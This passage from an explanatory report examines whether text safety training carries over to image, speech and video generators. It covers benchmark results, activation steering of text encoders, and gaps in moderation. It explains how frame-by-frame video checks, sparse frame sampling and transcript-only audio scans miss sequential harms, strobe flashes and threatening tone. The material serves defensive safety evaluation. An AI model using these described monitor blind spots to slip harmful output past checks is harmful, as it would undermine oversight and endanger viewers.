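A model's pictures sometimes score as safer than its text. In Uni-SafeBench, 63.6% of Bagel's pictures were safe, compared with 38.6% of its answers when a user asked a harmful question about a harmless image. But the two tasks cover different mixtures of harm, and for physical and mental harm, only 30.0% of the pictures were safe, compared with 62.3% of the answers. UniSAFE also found Bagel less safe in pictures than in text. Bagel's pictures scored best on privacy, but Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because the model can't draw recognizable people. Bagel's results are therefore weak evidence that text alignment protected its pictures.

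Planning in text before drawing is more promising. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Unsafe by Reciprocity*, gave Bagel and Janus-Pro 2,215 prompts for sexual content. In one condition the model drew directly from the prompt, and in the other it first wrote a plan for the picture. A vision-language model then judged whether each picture showed the harmful content:

| Prompt set | Bagel: direct | Bagel: plan first | Janus-Pro: direct | Janus-Pro: plan first |
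|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual prompts | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% | 64.2% |
| Borderline | 93.3% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 81.4% |
| Explicit | 95.3% | 88.7% | 97.4% | 81.0% |

Wang and Huang also used the older detectors Q16 and NudeNet, for 18 comparisons in all. Planning lowered the unsafe share in 14 of them. All four exceptions involved Bagel, including all three of its results on I2P. Wang and Huang call the reduction consistent, which is true for Janus-Pro but too strong for Bagel. Jin and colleagues found that many I2P prompts are harmless, so planning may have had less unsafe content to remove.

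Wang and Huang read the plans and found that many described the scene in more neutral terms than the original prompt. Some of the models' caution in writing had apparently carried over to the pictures through the plans. The effect was modest, and the judge still rated most of the pictures from the borderline and explicit prompts as harmful.

OpenAI's thinking mode achieved a much larger reduction, cutting the share of violating images in the Images 2.0 test described earlier from 22.0% to 6.7% before any blocks. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Thinking mode also adds reasoning and web search, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. But it does show that a model can produce much safer images when developers train it to do so.

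Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred safety from language models to image generators more directly, without retraining the generators:

1. A language model processes 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one harmful and one safe. For example, one might describe a bloodied corpse on a sidewalk and the other a man lying still there.
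2. The software subtracts the language model's internal numbers for the harmful prompt from those for the safe one. The average of these differences, v, is a direction from harmful toward safe.
3. The software learns a map T from the language model's internal numbers to those of the image generator's text encoder. This step uses 27,000 harmless texts and no harmful ones.
4. During generation, the software changes the encoding h of each token in the prompt to h + α · T(v), where α sets the strength. It also rescales T(v) to suit the generator.

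The table shows the share of pictures that Q16 or NudeNet flagged on the I2P prompts, with Llama 3.1 as the language model. The researchers tried several kinds of map, two of which appear here. Ridge regression generally preserved picture quality better, while the rigid map, a type of rotation, usually removed more harm:

| Steering | FLUX.1 Schnell | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
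| None | 30.7% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random direction | 28.1% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Direction learned from the generator's own encoder | 8.5% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Transferred direction, ridge regression | 11.0% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Transferred direction, rigid map | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

With ridge regression, the transferred direction worked nearly as well as one learned from the generator's own encoder using harmful prompts. Comparing this with the random direction shows how much of the improvement comes from just disturbing the generator. On FLUX.1 Schnell, the random direction made little difference, so most of the improvement came from the safety direction. On Z-Image-Turbo, the random direction produced about two-thirds of the reduction achieved with ridge regression.

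The strongest results came with a large loss of picture quality. Poppi and colleagues measured quality with FID, which scores how much a set of generated pictures differs from a reference set. Lower scores are better. On Z-Image-Turbo, FID rose from 31.7 without steering to 42.2 with ridge regression and 73.5 with the rigid map. The generator that achieved the near-perfect 0.2% was therefore also much worse at drawing harmless pictures.

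The method behind this transfer changes only the text encoder, so the generator receives a milder description and draws that. The experiment shows that different models represent harmful descriptions in similar ways and that developers can use this similarity, although Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo both use models from the Qwen family as their text encoders. It doesn't show that the part of the generator that makes the picture has learned to avoid harm.

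Poppi and colleagues also tried the method on the video generator Wan2.2. With the strongest steering, the detectors flagged about 7% of clips from 286 harmful prompts. They compare this with about 75%, but that figure comes from steering Wan2.2 toward harm, so the improvement over the unsteered generator is presumably smaller. The detectors examined only four frames from each clip.

Safety can therefore carry over from text to pictures, but not automatically. In the successful cases, the model planned in text, a developer trained it to make requests safe, or researchers altered the encoding of the prompt. A model that goes straight from the request to the picture is most at risk, because its training in text may never apply. A developer who wants such a model to refuse will have to train and test it separately on picture requests.

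### Speech

A spoken refusal consists of words, so safety training in text should carry over to a voice assistant more easily than to an image generator. Developers still train voice models directly for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had used the same infrastructure as for its flagship models to train GPT-Live-1, its default voice model for paying users, to respond safely. GPT-Live-1 can also delegate more complex work to other models, whose safety training then affects the results. OpenAI's evaluations include this delegation, so they reflect how people use the product but make it hard to tell how safe the voice model would be alone.

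The words are only part of what can make speech harmful. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) cites research showing that tone, pitch, volume and rhythm can make speech seem more toxic or its intent clearer. For example, "I know where you live" can be friendly in one tone of voice and threatening in another. Training on written answers can't teach a model the difference, because the text is the same.

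Speech generators also let people say harmful things in someone else's voice. If someone published hateful recordings in a well-known synthetic voice, such as one of OpenAI's, listeners might question the company's safeguards. The harm depends partly on who seems to be speaking, which a written answer doesn't convey.

Much of the evidence on tone concerns speech that models receive rather than speech they generate. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tests whether voice assistants consider who is speaking, how they speak and where they are. In one group of 400 cases, the user makes a sensitive request while someone else is audible in the background, and the assistant should warn the user or postpone its answer. The paper cites earlier work in which leading models detected risks specific to vocal cues only slightly better than chance. A model that can't detect a threat in a user's voice may also miss one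 in its own, but this is an inference, and the two tasks could be quite different.

Automated graders may have the same weakness. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests whether models that grade spoken answers use vocal cues. It relies mainly on synthetic speech, which lets researchers isolate those cues but may not represent the variety of real voices. A provider would need to run a similar test before using such a model to check speech for a menacing or sexual tone.

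*RedVox* (2026) tests the safety of speech models in five languages but covers only what speakers say, not their tone. It found that GPT-Realtime2 gave unusually many safe but unrelated answers, which suggests that the model had trouble understanding non-native speakers. A simple safety score would count these answers as successes, just as it would count safe pictures from an image generator that can't draw what the prompt describes.

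Commercial checks on generated speech also focus on words. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* describes automatic scans of speech transcripts for its video generator, Sora, and acknowledges that perfect protection for audio is difficult. Like other checks on transcripts, these scans miss tone, the speaker's identity and background sounds.

### Video

A check that judges frames one at a time can miss a harmful sequence, as in the earlier example of a person stepping over a railing. *TrajShield* (2026) separates such harms from those that are already explicit in the prompt and that a check can find in individual frames. Let s(f) be 1 if frame f is unsafe by itself and 0 if it isn't. For a video with T frames, a frame-by-frame check computes

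risk = max(s(f₁), s(f₂), …, s(f_T))

The formula sets the risk to 1 if any frame is unsafe and to 0 if every frame is harmless by itself, even if the frames together show someone poisoning a drink and handing it to a guest. Reordering the frames wouldn't change the result, so the formula can't capture a harm that depends on their sequence.

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) found that safety filters for video generators miss harm that arises from combining parts that are harmless on their own. In some of the test cases, an action was unsafe only when the frames were viewed in sequence. In others, innocent elements together created an unsafe meaning. The researchers had a vision-language model judge the action across eight frames in order, and separately had it judge one frame at a time, with instructions to ignore context and motion. Even the eight-frame method leaves gaps, because eight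 evenly spaced frames from a five-second clip are more than half a second apart.

Some harms, such as flashing, depend on timing alone. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for video models, includes rapid flashes that could trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A check that samples two frames a second could miss a clip that goes from black to white and back ten times a second. Exactly five cycles pass between samples, so every sampled frame could be white. Text alignment does little to prevent this harm, because a written description of a strobe light can't cause a seizure.

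OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025. Its system card describes safety models that examine prompts, output frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scenes. A good scene description could reveal that someone poisoned a drink, but it probably wouldn't record how often the screen flashed. OpenAI also set stricter policies for Sora than for images because Sora's output is more realistic and includes motion and sound.

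These harms need different checks. A program that measures changes in brightness could detect dangerous flashing without understanding the scene. To detect the poisoning, a model has to process enough frames, in order, to connect the poison with the drink the guest accepts.
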